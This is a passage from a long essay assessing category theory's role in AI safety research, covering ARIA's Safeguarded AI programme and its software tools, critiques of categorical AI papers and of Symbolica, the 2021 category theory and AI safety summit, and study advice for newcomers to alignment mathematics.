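| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | A type theory that can express functors and universal properties directly in code | Closed |

Four of the other 13 projects had also closed, so there is no sign that ARIA singled out category theory for cuts. A project may also have closed because it was finished.

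In a comment on *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Capucci said that much of the category theorists' part was putting together existing work, such as model checking, program verification and Baez's work on composing systems, and that the innovation was mostly in doing it all at once. If he is right, we should judge the programme more by whether the combined tools work than by new theorems.

### Changes of plan

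The 2024 plan had three technical areas: tools, machine learning and applications. The second was to adapt leading AI models to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for this work, almost a third of the programme's budget, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

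ARIA then cancelled the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities without special training, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. This made the categorical work more central, because the programme now depended on building a good toolkit and on ordinary AI models being able to use it.

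The theory teams had a harder autumn. Myers was supposed to integrate their many formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog from 20 November, Baez reported that Dalrymple had cut "all but a few teams" from the main project and left them free to work on whatever they liked. The main project would concentrate on three things:

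- a "categorical core", software for programming with categorical concepts
- DOTS, Libkind and Myers's framework
- example applications, including one by Master on coloured Petri nets.

Baez wasn't a member of the project and apologised in advance for any errors. ARIA's list still had 15 active theory projects nine months later, which is compatible with his account because a team can keep its grant after its work stops feeding into the main product. His account also suggests that a common mathematical language wasn't enough to make integration easy, since most of the teams he had listed already used category theory and still needed somebody to fit their formalisms together.

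In early 2026, Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple, and he became a technical adviser. ARIA's directors usually serve for three years, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA said the handover did not change the tool builders' contracts, funding or objectives. Dalrymple has since proposed different kinds of safety ideas. The Cognitive Revolution's July 2026 interview *Alignment with Awakening* reports his proposal for a council of five to 31 centres of power, made up of diverse AI agents, so that no single defector matters.

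The applications changed as well. ARIA first planned to demonstrate the method on physical systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and funded a first phase of projects. It then dropped the second phase in favour of cybersecurity, which it considered more urgent. By October 2026, it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* also advertises £20 million for teams that build critical software with machine-checked proofs. Hired attackers will then try to break the software.

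This change makes the programme a weaker test of category theory. The best argument for a categorical foundation was that real systems mix continuous, discrete and random behaviour. Ordinary software is mostly discrete, and engineers already know how to verify it. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel that withstood sustained attacks in a US defence programme, including on a manned helicopter. Its developers had published their proof by 2009, long before Safeguarded AI.

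### The comparison with databases

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann says the programme is betting on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" and compares its greatest ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Codd proposed storing data in tables and retrieving it with a small set of logical operations, so that users didn't need to know how the computer stored it. The database language SQL grew from this idea. Ammann wants a similar foundation for uncertain knowledge that people build up from parts, with AI agents as its heaviest users.

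She also wants the software to store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text, to let many agents work on separate copies and merge the results, and to accept a claim only together with a proof. She lists category theory as one of five sources for this infrastructure, alongside distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers. Codd's model succeeded partly because people could use it without reading his mathematics, and the programme's tools will also need to be usable by people who haven't read the mathematics behind them.

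### What exists

CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling software, is the most visible product of the categorical approach. The institute demonstrated it to the programme's researchers in August 2025. The CatColab design document *Set-theoretic models of double theories* shows how little it takes to specify a modelling language. The specification for one class of differential equations has one kind of object, a state variable, and one kind of arrow, a contribution from a list of variables to a single variable. To model an epidemic, a user might add a contribution from the list "susceptible, infected" to "infected". The software would turn this into the term k × susceptible × infected in the growth rate of infections.

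HASH, a start-up that the programme funds, offers an editor called Petrinaut for stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. In an ordinary Petri net, tokens move between places when events occur. In these nets, each token also carries data, the data can change continuously, and events happen at random times. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), where the programme's teams publish essays, uses one to model a haulage firm with eight trucks, two service bays and two technicians. Each truck is a token with 19 pieces of data, including the wear on its brakes, engine and tyres. A truck is more likely to break down as its weakest part wears, so the firm must weigh the cost of early servicing against the cost of a breakdown.

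For nets with finitely many states, a computer can list every state the system can reach and so prove that a dangerous one is unreachable. This doesn't work directly once tokens carry continuous quantities such as brake wear. The notebook calls guarantees for models with both continuous quantities and randomness "an open research problem". Simulation still gives estimates, but the programme set out to improve on that kind of evidence. The nets came from research on air safety, not from category theory. *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, seeks money to develop the missing methods in categorical language.

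The categorical core probably became alifib, Hadzihasanovic's browser-based programming language and proof assistant. Baez had expected Hadzihasanovic to help build the core, but the August 2026 ARIA SgAI Notebook post presenting alifib doesn't use the term "categorical core". In alifib, every program and every run of a program is a diagram.

Suppose the only rule is that "ab" may become "ba". Applying it three times turns the word abab into bbaa. The word is a one-dimensional diagram, a row of letters. The run, which is the sequence of swaps, is a two-dimensional diagram with the first word along one edge, the last word along the opposite edge and the three swaps in between. The runs of a program that rewrites runs would be three-dimensional diagrams, and so on.

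One small checker can therefore verify both a program and what happened when it ran. If a user asks for 57 × (12 + 30), alifib can return a record of the whole calculation, ending in 2394, instead of just the number. AI agents can use the same engine, and the checker treats their steps the same way as a person's. By the test for software, this is a gain from a categorical design, because the guarantee covers the run as well as the program. So far the examples are small, and the post gives no measurements of performance on large programs.

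The theory behind this is harder to find. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026, according to Azimuth, but it doesn't seem to have appeared publicly by early December. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, 2026), presented at a Topos Institute seminar in late August, cites Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper for the framework, so work on DOTS is continuing. But the 2025 paper leaves the general theorems about behaviour for later, and until they appear, outsiders can't judge how much of the promised definition exists.

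There is also little public evidence that anyone outside the programme relies on its software. HASH has come closest. ARIA reports that HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building tools with industrial partners. Working with these partners is a useful test of Petrinaut, but not of the categorical tools, because users can build and simulate Petri nets without category theory.

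### Success and failure by the end of 2027

The original goal was for an AI system with safety guarantees to outperform existing operations in at least one field, in both efficiency and robustness, with full deployment there worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. Ammann now considers timely international agreement of that kind less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient to AI. She defines success during the programme as applications that demonstrate AI-assisted verification on important systems, and a toolkit that makes those demonstrations possible.

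The second half of that definition matters most for category theory. Ammann also says that the application teams use current capabilities, while the toolkit is a long-term bet. The cybersecurity teams could therefore produce excellent verified software with existing proof assistants, which would show the value of formal verification but not a need for categories. The toolkit would pass a fair test if an application team, or better still an outside group, used it to verify something much harder to verify with existing tools. A controller for a physical process with random disturbances would be the most convincing case, because the categorical foundations are meant for that kind of system.

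The approach will have failed by its own standard if the languages have no usable definition by the end of 2027, or if the programme's own application teams ignore the definition. A partial result is more likely. Ink & Switch, a software laboratory and one of the funded teams, wrote of the programme's goals in Manifund's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", but it expected to leave useful open-source components behind.

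Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, but hasn't settled who will maintain the toolkit then. If the comparison with Codd holds, who maintains it could decide the outcome, because commercial relational databases appeared about a decade after his paper.

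## The case against, and the replies

Safeguarded AI has until the end of 2027 to show what a categorical toolkit can do. Sceptics argue that category theory only organises results other people have found, that no important result in AI depends on it, that it analyses concepts without supplying tools, and that abstract theory goes astray when nobody checks it against data. The last argument applies equally to other abstract theories, so it counts less against category theory in particular.

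### Organising what others have found

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi apparently wrote the plainest statement of the first argument, for LessWrong's wiki entry on category theory. Shimi suggested that one reason people disagreed about the theory's usefulness for problems such as AI safety might be that it "usually comes after the results, to structure them" and to link them to results in other fields. A later editor replaced this sentence with a claim that current research is useful and relevant to AI safety, but gave no example.

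The argument's first premise is that people usually bring category theory to a subject after others have found its main results. Its second is that alignment theorists need new results more than tidier versions of old ones, which is hard to dispute because they have few results so far. The first premise fits much of categorical probability, where d-separation and the theorems about sufficient statistics are older than their categorical versions. It fits Cartesian frames less well. Category theorists had studied Chu spaces for decades before Garrabrant used them to ask what an agent can control and observe, although his main theorem on that question didn't need them. Reorganising known ideas can also lead to new findings, as when Lorenz and Tull found that a categorical definition of abstraction was stricter than its inventors had thought.

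The charge of relabelling is easiest to test on papers that recast AI systems as categories, by asking what the papers prove about those systems.

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, a working paper by de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), proposes a common language for comparing designs such as reinforcement learning and AIXI. It describes each design in layers. The syntax fixes which modules exist and how they connect. The knowledge layer fixes what kinds of information an agent can hold and how it may transform them. A further layer contains constraints that every working version must satisfy. In the paper's example of a car assembly line, the syntax requires the axle to go on before the wheels, while the knowledge layer determines whether a person tightens the bolts one by one or a robot tightens them all at once. A concrete agent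 is a pair of functors, which turn the syntax and the knowledge layer into actual sets and processes.

The three authors list more than a dozen statements as theorems in an appendix and leave the proofs to future work. They acknowledge that they have not yet used their machinery to derive "non-trivial mathematical results", which they need to show that the framework is more than a descriptive language.

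Some of the statements would be uninformative even if they were proved. One is that two components of an agent are isomorphic if and only if their relations to every other component match. De los Riscos and colleagues take this as a mathematical basis for the idea that cognitive functions emerge from how components interact. But it is a standard consequence of the Yoneda lemma and holds in every category, including the whole numbers ordered by divisibility, so it can't be a discovery about cognition. Another is that AIXI doesn't split into two independent modules. One of the assumptions behind this statement is that AIXI chooses actions by a "globally coupled" computation, which is already most of the conclusion.

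The most informative passage is a remark that neural networks generally don't meet one of the framework's requirements. The framework requires a square to commute, meaning that updating an agent's internal parameters and then reading off its estimates should give the same result as reading off the estimates and then updating them. An agent that stores its estimates in a table does meet this requirement.

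Suppose a small network has one adjustable weight w, and values one action at w and another at 2w. It starts with w = 0, and experience shows that the first action is worth 1. An agent that stores its estimates in a table, moving halfway towards the new evidence, would raise the first estimate to 0.5 and leave the second at 0. The network also moves w halfway, to 0.5, but this raises the second estimate to 1. The square fails to commute because the network generalises from one action to the other, which is one of the main reasons to use a network. De los Riscos and colleagues suggest weakening the requirement but leave the details open. Until somebody works them out, the strict definition excludes most agents that learn with neural networks.

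*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) breaks down the transformer, the network design behind large language models, into 20 kinds of elementary operation, such as looking up the vector for a word, averaging, and normalising a layer. An object in its category of transformers is a set of labelled operations, ordered by which must come before which. The order must not contain an "N", which is four steps a, b, c and d where a comes before b and d, c comes before d, and no other pair is ordered. This condition ensures that the whole process can be built by putting pieces one after another or side by side. An arrow is a function that preserves the labels and the order.

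Wang checks that these arrows compose, so transformers form a category, and then states that the category has products and a final object, meaning one that receives exactly one arrow from every object. As printed, this is wrong, because Wang's definition requires one step to come before another exactly when their images do. Two different steps therefore can't have the same image, so no object can receive an arrow from an object with more steps.

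Perhaps Wang meant the condition to run in one direction only, since the proof that arrows compose uses only one direction. A final object then exists, but products don't always exist. The product of a two-step process and a three-step process would have to consist of pairs of steps, with one pair before another if the first is no later in either process. The pairs (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 2) then form an N, which the definition forbids.

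Allowing N's would fix the mathematics, but we would still learn nothing from the category about what a transformer does. If the labels only name kinds of operation, two networks with the same layout are the same object, even if their developers trained one to help its users and the other to deceive them.

The charge of relabelling is therefore fair for both papers. That is weak evidence about category theory in general, because any fashionable formalism attracts papers like these. A better paper would choose arrows that rule something out and derive a consequence that was new to AI researchers. Proposals for new foundations keep coming. Mahadevan's *Rethinking AI* proposes functors as a theoretical basis for the whole of AI. It presents recent work as generalising well-known formalisms such as causal inference and deep learning, but, as with the two earlier papers, those formalisms existed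 before the categorical version.

### No result that depends on it

In October 2025, Pierre R relayed a question from a category theory professor, who wanted to know whether category theory was necessary for anything in AI. She compared AI with the study of Hopf algebras, which are algebras with an extra operation for splitting elements apart. As Pierre R understood her, category theory is necessary in that field to reach certain classification theorems.

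James Deikun granted that category theory probably hasn't been essential to any important result in AI. But Deikun thought this was weak evidence, because engineers build AI by "vibe-guided experimentation" and use hardly any theory at all. The sceptic's argument also assumes that if category theory were going to be essential to such a result, it would have been by now.

How strongly the lack of results counts against category theory depends on how likely results were by now. Suppose we start at even odds that category theory can be essential to some important result. If such a result had a 10% chance of appearing by now, assuming category theory can be essential to one, then seeing none lowers our estimate from 50% to 47%. If the chance was 80%, the estimate drops to 17%. Deikun argues that the chance was low, because the whole field has so few theoretical results that practitioners use.

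But the professor asked about non-trivial results in neural networks, algorithms or any other part of AI, not just results that practitioners use. Theorists prove many such results, whether or not engineers read them, so category theory has had more opportunities than Deikun's reply suggests. The nearest candidates are in probability, such as Fritz's theorem about reversing kernels, but that theorem answered a question that was already about categories.

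Ryan Wisnesky gave an example that both sides could use. Some 20 years ago, a major goal of database theorists was to find out which logic programming languages are closed under composition, meaning that combining two programs in the language always gives another program in it. Although the question was directly about composition, they didn't think of themselves as doing category theory. A sceptic can conclude that clever people manage without it. A defender can answer that they were working out parts of it by hand, and that a shared theory would save the next field from repeating that work.

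John Baez conceded to Pierre R that theorems in applied category theory often merely show that the software makes sense. Earlier, in June 2025, a reader of Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024) had asked which concrete machine learning problems categories were solving. Baez thought category theory was better at solving abstract ones. If he is right, the sceptics are mostly right about the theorems, and the remaining question is whether the software is any good.

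### Questions instead of tools

In May 2021, category theorists and AI safety researchers met to see how they could help each other. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant organised the summit, *Finding the Right Abstractions*, with money from the Long Term Future Fund. It ran online for six mornings over three weeks. The AI safety researchers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Pactum AI, a company that automates contract negotiations. The category theorists came from the Topos Institute, UC Riverside, Stanford, Oxford and Johns Hopkins.

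Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, was the official recorder and moved between conversations. He noticed that people in AI safety often asked a question and that someone else, usually a category theorist, responded by questioning its main concept.

For example, when a safety researcher wanted to control AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, a category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Another safety researcher brought up the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that harms everyone in pursuit of a trivial goal, and had to consider whether a large corporation is one already. In a conversation about truthful AI, a category theorist objected that every model includes things that aren't in the world. The safety researcher replied that some models, such as a flat earth, are simply wrong. The category theorist agreed that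 some are better than others but insisted that none is true, and the safety researcher asked how anyone could work on the problem while accepting that paradox.

Hirsh sympathised philosophically with the category theorists, so his criticism of them is good evidence for the sceptics. He thought it must be frustrating "to be heckled in this way" by people who, in most of the conversations he heard, made no explicit attempt to move on to providing tools.

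The objection is that taking a concept apart helps only if something better replaces it, and that the category theorists mostly offered no replacement. Hirsh replies that mathematicians have often begun this way, by dropping an assumption they had applied to everything and then replacing it with a structure that worked. Russell's paradox came from assuming that any description defines a set, including "the set of all sets that don't contain themselves". Mathematicians instead listed permitted ways of making new sets from old ones. The Banach–Tarski paradox, which involves cutting a ball into finitely many pieces and reassembling them into two balls of the same size, came from assuming that every set has a volume, so mathematicians now specify which sets have one.

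Hirsh also includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and suggests that one can respond by giving up the assumption that every statement is either true or false. That example is weaker, because the standard systems of arithmetic without this assumption are also incomplete.

The new rules for sets excluded the paradox but kept nearly all the mathematics done with the old ones. A good replacement for "control" should likewise resolve the thermostat puzzle and still let safety researchers state their concerns. Neither of the two repairs needed category theory, so the precedents support careful definitions in general rather than category theory in particular.

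Garrabrant's definition of control, published seven months earlier, was a suitable tool for the thermostat. Suppose the heater must run one hour a day for each degree between the setting and the outside temperature.

| | freezing day (0°) | cool day (10°) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| set to 20° | room at 20°, heater on for 20 hours | room at 20°, heater on for 10 hours |
| set to 15° | room at 15°, heater on for 15 hours | room at 15°, heater on for 5 hours |

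If we treat the setting as the thermostat's choice, the thermostat controls whether the room is at 18 degrees or above, because one row ensures it and the other prevents it. The weather controls whether the heater runs for more than 12 hours, because one column ensures it and the other prevents it. Specifying which event we mean therefore resolves the puzzle. A thermostat that nobody can adjust has only one row and controls nothing. This answer uses rows and columns but none of category theory's arrows, and it came from the AI safety side of the meeting.

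Some of the summit's lectures did offer categorical tools. David Jaz Myers described sheaves, which combine many local models that need not agree, and said that cohomology, a branch of mathematics, records how they can disagree. For example, suppose reports say that Ann's clock is an hour ahead of Bob's, Bob's is an hour ahead of Carol's, and Carol's is an hour ahead of Ann's. Any one of these reports could be true, but they can't all be, because the differences around the loop add up to three hours instead of zero. Cohomology measures obstructions of this kind. Such a measure is more useful to a safety researcher than hearing that no model is true, though it is still far from enough to make an AI truthful.

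Hirsh ended by proposing another summit, *Testing the Right Abstractions*, where both groups would apply the abstractions and find out whether any were good for the job. It is unclear whether it ever took place. The nearest thing to it has been David Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple had recorded a conversation with Jaan Tallinn for the 2021 summit about the central concerns of AI safety and where category theory might help. Three of that summit's lecturers, Myers, Spivak and Sophie Libkind, were later on one of the programme's teams.

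### Theory without experiments

The broadest argument concerns agent foundations as a whole. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why people in the field don't run experiments, and compares asking for them to asking why a theorist hasn't soldered a prototype. Most scientists observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that with AI we already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will follow. Nobody can experiment on powerful agents because none exists, and building one would be too dangerous. Altair thinks current models don't display the relevant phenomenon.

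The longest reply came from a commenter who doesn't work in AI safety. It amounts to this:

1. For any complicated part of the world, there are far more elegant mathematical models that fail to describe it than models that succeed.
2. Elegance doesn't tell them apart. It seems to, because people hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and never about the rest.
3. Observation does tell them apart, and agent foundations researchers don't plan to make any.
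4. So nobody has good reason to expect their models to be among the successful ones.

The commenter also disputed the claim that there is nothing to observe. Humans are generally intelligent and partly agent-like, and anyone can test current AI models cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, why would it apply to the first powerful AI? Answering even a basic question, such as how well the word "agent" fits the systems we care about, seems to require data.

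A defender listed ideas that began with thought instead of measurement, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Galileo's relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The defender added that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that the rare theoretical successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures. The commenter answered that such theories succeeded because scientists checked them against experiments and repaired or discarded the versions that failed.

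The commenter is right about the physics. Turing machines are a better precedent for Altair, who compares agent foundations to the theory of computation. Turing worked out much of that theory in 1936 without experiments, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The commenter doubts whether agency resembles computation, since few concepts have been as easy to make precise as computation was.

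Theorists of computation did have non-experimental evidence that they had found the right definition. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Definitions of agency haven't converged like this. Biehl and Virgo's definition includes every machine whose updates aren't random, while Dennett's intentional stance includes only systems that we predict better by treating them as agents. A theorem that several independent definitions of agency agree on a wide class of systems would be the best evidence theorists could offer without an experiment.

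The objection applies just as strongly to work that uses no categories, such as Garrabrant's proofs about finite factored sets and Wentworth and Lorell's about natural latents. Anyone who accepts it should doubt every theory of agency that nobody has tried out on a trained model.

Category theory's generality adds a difficulty of its own. If a framework can describe every possible agent, no observation of an agent can conflict with it, so experiments can't correct it. This needn't be a fault if the framework is used as a language. Differential equations can describe almost any motion, and physicists learned something by proposing particular equations that could have been wrong. Category theorists who work on AI likewise have to add a claim that could turn out to be false.

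### Symbolica and categorical deep learning

They have come closest to doing so in machine learning, starting from symmetry. When a convolutional network looks for cats in a photograph, shifting the photograph and then processing it gives roughly the same result as processing it and then shifting the output. These two routes form a commuting square, which designers build into the network so that it doesn't have to learn to recognise cats separately in each position. Group theory describes such squares for reversible changes, such as shifts and rotations.

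Categorical deep learning extends the idea to irreversible changes, such as adding an item to a list. You can find the total of a list by starting from 0 and adding each item in turn. Here too a square commutes, since extending the list and then finding its total gives the same number as finding the total first and then adding the new item. Recurrent networks, which engineers had used for decades, have the same form because they apply one learned update to each item in turn. The 2024 position paper *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, by Bruno Gavranović, Paul Lessard and four colleagues, recovered both recurrent networks and symmetry constraints as cases of one construction.

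So far this fits the complaint that category theory comes after the results. But Gavranović also made a testable claim. In a comment on Baez's 2024 post, he argued that transformers learn symmetries well but fail at tasks with a recursive structure. If he was right, networks with that structure built in should do better at those tasks.

Symbolica, a start-up founded by the former Tesla engineer George Morgan, first planned to replace neural networks with hypergraph rewriting, which computes by applying rules to networks of symbols (Morgan, 2023, *Symbolic Machine Learning Startup Hiring Researchers*). Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla gave Morgan the first $2 million to prove the value of category theory. Gavranović and Lessard, who led the company's research, corrected this account under Baez's post. They said the money had been for symbolic reasoning, and that the company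 had switched to categories only about five months earlier, after the hypergraph approach proved unviable. The company then raised another $31 million, which they credited partly to the categorical plans and partly to a separate engineering team's work on a new kind of text model.

In a 2024 job advertisement, *Senior Category Theory Scientist*, Symbolica said it wanted networks that reason about structured data with "an interpretable and verifiable logic", and that it planned to apply them to writing code and proving theorems. These aims matter to safety researchers too, because people could check such a network's reasoning.

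The plan didn't last. According to Baez, Symbolica hired well-known category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, but Morgan was never fully convinced and still preferred hypergraphs. After further disagreements, he fired some of the category theorists, and one resigned. Nondisclosure agreements prevent them from discussing it publicly. When Baez circulated a draft of this account in February 2025, Wisnesky said he had always thought of Symbolica as a company that worked on large language models.

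Symbolica's blog posts from December 2025 to March 2026 are all about Agentica, its software for building agents on top of other companies' models. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes one such agent, whose method involves no category theory. The agent, written in 350 lines of Python, solves puzzles by working out a hidden rule from examples. It writes a program for the rule, runs it on the examples, corrects it, and can pass subtasks to further agents. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6, it solved 85% of the public puzzles at $6.94 each, while the model without Agentica solved 79% at $3.81 each.

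In March 2026 a similar agent scored 36% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a harder test made of unfamiliar games, where the best models without Agentica scored less than 1%. General-purpose models have since overtaken the agent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that lets the model keep its reasoning between requests. The comparison with Symbolica is rough because these scores are for a different, semi-private set of games. The test's organisers also noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Morgan had left Tesla because he doubted that scaling up existing techniques would be enough, but structured reasoning of roughly the kind Symbolica wanted to design has now appeared in a large general-purpose model, although nobody can verify its logic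 in the way the job advertisement promised.

Symbolica's history is weak evidence about the mathematics. The company changed direction twice in about two years, and the people who could explain why aren't free to. Its recent posts contain no comparison between a categorical network and an ordinary one on recursive tasks, so the company has not publicly tested Gavranović's claim. The history is better evidence about usefulness in practice, because a well-funded company with expert staff tried the approach and its published successes came from something else.

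### The case for patience

Defenders can point out that category theory has taken decades to produce results before. In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. A theory of the shapes these equations define seemed a possible route to a proof, but the usual way of studying shapes relies on their open subsets, and these shapes have too few. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators built a theory that used certain arrows into the shape instead. Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last conjecture in a paper published in 1974, 29 years after Eilenberg and Mac Lane's paper. The professor was hoping to hear of a similar example in AI.

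Programming languages are another example. A program that may fail isn't quite a function from inputs to outputs, because it sometimes returns an error. A program that tosses coins returns a probability distribution, like a Markov kernel. Each kind needs its own rule for running one program after another. In 1989 Eugenio Moggi showed that one categorical definition, the monad, covers these rules and many others. Category theorists had been studying monads since the late 1950s. In the 1990s the designers of Haskell adopted them for input and output, and programmers who have never studied category theory now use them every day.

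These successes are open to the commenter's objection about selection, since nobody keeps a list of the categorical projects that led nowhere. They also began with exactly stated problems, whereas alignment theorists are still looking for definitions. The origin of category theory is a better precedent for defenders, because Eilenberg and Mac Lane invented categories to define what topologists meant by "natural". If "agent" is also an informal term that categories can make precise, alignment is the right sort of problem for category theory.

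The objection about time scale is harder to answer. Both examples took around 30 years from the first abstract definitions to the result. Alignment theorists want their definitions before anyone builds the systems they are worried about. If those systems are built within a few years, useful results from category theory will probably come too late.

Defenders also say that the work is cheap, because a theorist needs a salary but no data centre. Definitions of agency are unlikely to make AI systems more dangerous, though the same can't be said of categorical deep learning, which aims to make networks more capable. Given the stakes, even a small chance of success could justify the cost. But that reasoning supports every inexpensive long shot equally. It is a reason to fund some abstract theory, while choosing between category theory, game theory and learning theory requires evidence about how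 they compare.

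## Should a newcomer learn it?

Unlike a funder, who can support several theories at once, a student has to decide what to study first. Researchers have been advising students on this since before most of the work described so far existed.

### What the study guides advised

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013), an early MIRI course list, named 22 university courses for people who wanted to work on "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same problem as alignment. The list started with cognitive science, went through linear algebra, logic, probability and machine learning, and ended with model theory and category theory. Helm described category theory as the precise way to check whether structures in one branch of mathematics represent the same structures in another, and hoped it would help import tools for problems of self-reference, truth and consistency.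 Deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, was mentioned only in the last line.

The recommended book was Benjamin Pierce's *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, which is about 80 pages long. One student who worked through it in 2013 got most of the benefit from the exercises, and the first five cleared up several misconceptions. The student thought category theory was worth learning for people in mathematics, programming or physics, but advised programmers to learn a purely functional language first. A programmer who had also done the exercises was less impressed, and called recommending the book to anyone who wants to program AI "cargo-cult".

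In November 2014, MIRI replaced Helm's list with a guide by Nate Soares that kept category theory but gave it less prominence (MIRI, 2014). *A Guide to MIRI's Research* treats computation, logic and probability as the basics. It puts category theory near the end, with linear algebra and topology, among subjects that are "not necessary in order to understand MIRI's active research" but often useful for new research. The reason given for learning category theory is still that it makes tools easier to carry from one field to another.

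The guide has changed little since 2015, but a 2019 note quotes Scott Garrabrant's advice on what mathematics to study for agent foundations. He found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and later classes much less so. He also suggested learning enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is a value x with f(x) = x.

One of these theorems comes from category theory, and a newcomer can prove the version for sets in a few lines. Suppose each element a of a set A labels a function g_a from A to a set B, and every function from A to B has at least one label. Then every function f from B to itself has a fixed point. To prove this, let q(a) = f(g_a(a)). Since q is a function from A to B, it has a label, p. Then g_p(p) = q(p) = f(g_p(p)), so g_p(p) is a fixed point of f.

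By Cantor's theorem, no set has enough elements to label all the yes-or-no questions about its elements. The proof uses the fact that swapping yes and no leaves neither answer unchanged. In 1969 William Lawvere extended the argument from sets and functions to the objects and arrows of any suitable category, and his version explains the self-referring sentences in Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem, which causes the five-and-ten problem, also uses a self-referring sentence. An introductory course in category theory is enough to follow Lawvere's version, but someone who knows only the version for sets already has the main idea.

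Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) recommends far more study than most people manage, including chemistry, convex optimisation, microeconomics, biology and statistical mechanics, but not category theory. Wentworth warns against areas that "advertise extreme generality, but are rarely useful in practice" and adds that a lot of high-level mathematics is like this, without saying whether that includes category theory. Four years later, a reader who had studied the recommended subjects wrote that the list was close to complete and that the one extremely useful addition had been category theory, as a general way of describing generalisation. This is one person's experience, and the reader added that it remained to be seen whether any of the subjects would help improve the world.

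More recent teaching in mathematical alignment doesn't necessarily start with category theory either. In January 2025, Gergely and Kōshin announced a six-week online course, four hours a week, for people with the ability of a university mathematics student. The announcement lists topics from learning theory, such as how much data a learner needs before its predictions are probably close to right. The wider programme leads towards embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learners that can't fully model their environment.

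Reading the research may require more category theory. In Moby-Dick's March 2026 thread, Jonty Male linked to Baltieri and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation of the internal model principle, one of the papers being discussed at a conference at the time. Someone can follow the factory example with sets alone, but needs string diagrams and Markov categories to read the paper.

### What each line of work requires

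| Line of work | Learn first | Category theory needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartesian frames | Sets, functions and payoff tables | None for control and observation; morphisms for comparing and combining agents |
| Finite factored sets | Partitions, probability, combinatorics and factorising polynomials | None |
| Natural latents | Probability, causal graphs and information theory | None |
| Categorical probability and causal abstraction | Probability, matrices and causal graphs | String diagrams, functors and natural transformations |
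| Reading beliefs and goals into machines | State machines, Bayes' rule and decision processes | Little for the main ideas; string diagrams for some of the proofs |
| DOTS | State machines and differential equations | Monoidal categories, operads and double categories |
| Verified software | Programming, logic and proof assistants | Usually none |
| Most empirical alignment work | Programming, machine learning and statistics | None |

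Five of the table's eight rows require probability or statistics, while only categorical probability and DOTS need category theory throughout. The table understates the difference, because many of the categorical results get their meaning from probability. A student who knew only the rules for string diagrams could find that the sprinkler and the rain may be dependent once the grass is known to be wet, but would need some probability to understand why.

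### What the time would otherwise buy

Someone who is comfortable with proofs can probably learn the basic vocabulary of categories, functors, natural transformations and products in a few weeks of part-time study, which is enough to read most of the definitions in the first half of the table. DOTS takes much longer to learn, because double categories generalise ideas that a newcomer hasn't met yet. Learning to read the papers fluently could easily take a year.

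A year spent on category theory would take time away from the basic subjects, which are also slow to learn. Wentworth read three textbooks and took two courses in linear algebra, then took two more courses in linear systems, before knowing the subject well. That knowledge was still useful to Wentworth, who had applied linear algebra to a problem about abstraction the day before writing the guide. Programming is useful even more widely, since a person who can program can test an idea about agents on a trained model.

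The comparison with algebra is closer. One reader told Wentworth that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the fundamentals of modern mathematics and that even applied researchers should learn them. Wentworth replied that these were the prerequisites to skip, because later courses review the useful parts when they are needed. If he is right, the same applies to a first course in category theory. Algebra has one advantage for a beginner, since category theory textbooks use groups, rings and vector spaces as examples. Someone who will need category theory later therefore loses little by learning some algebra first.

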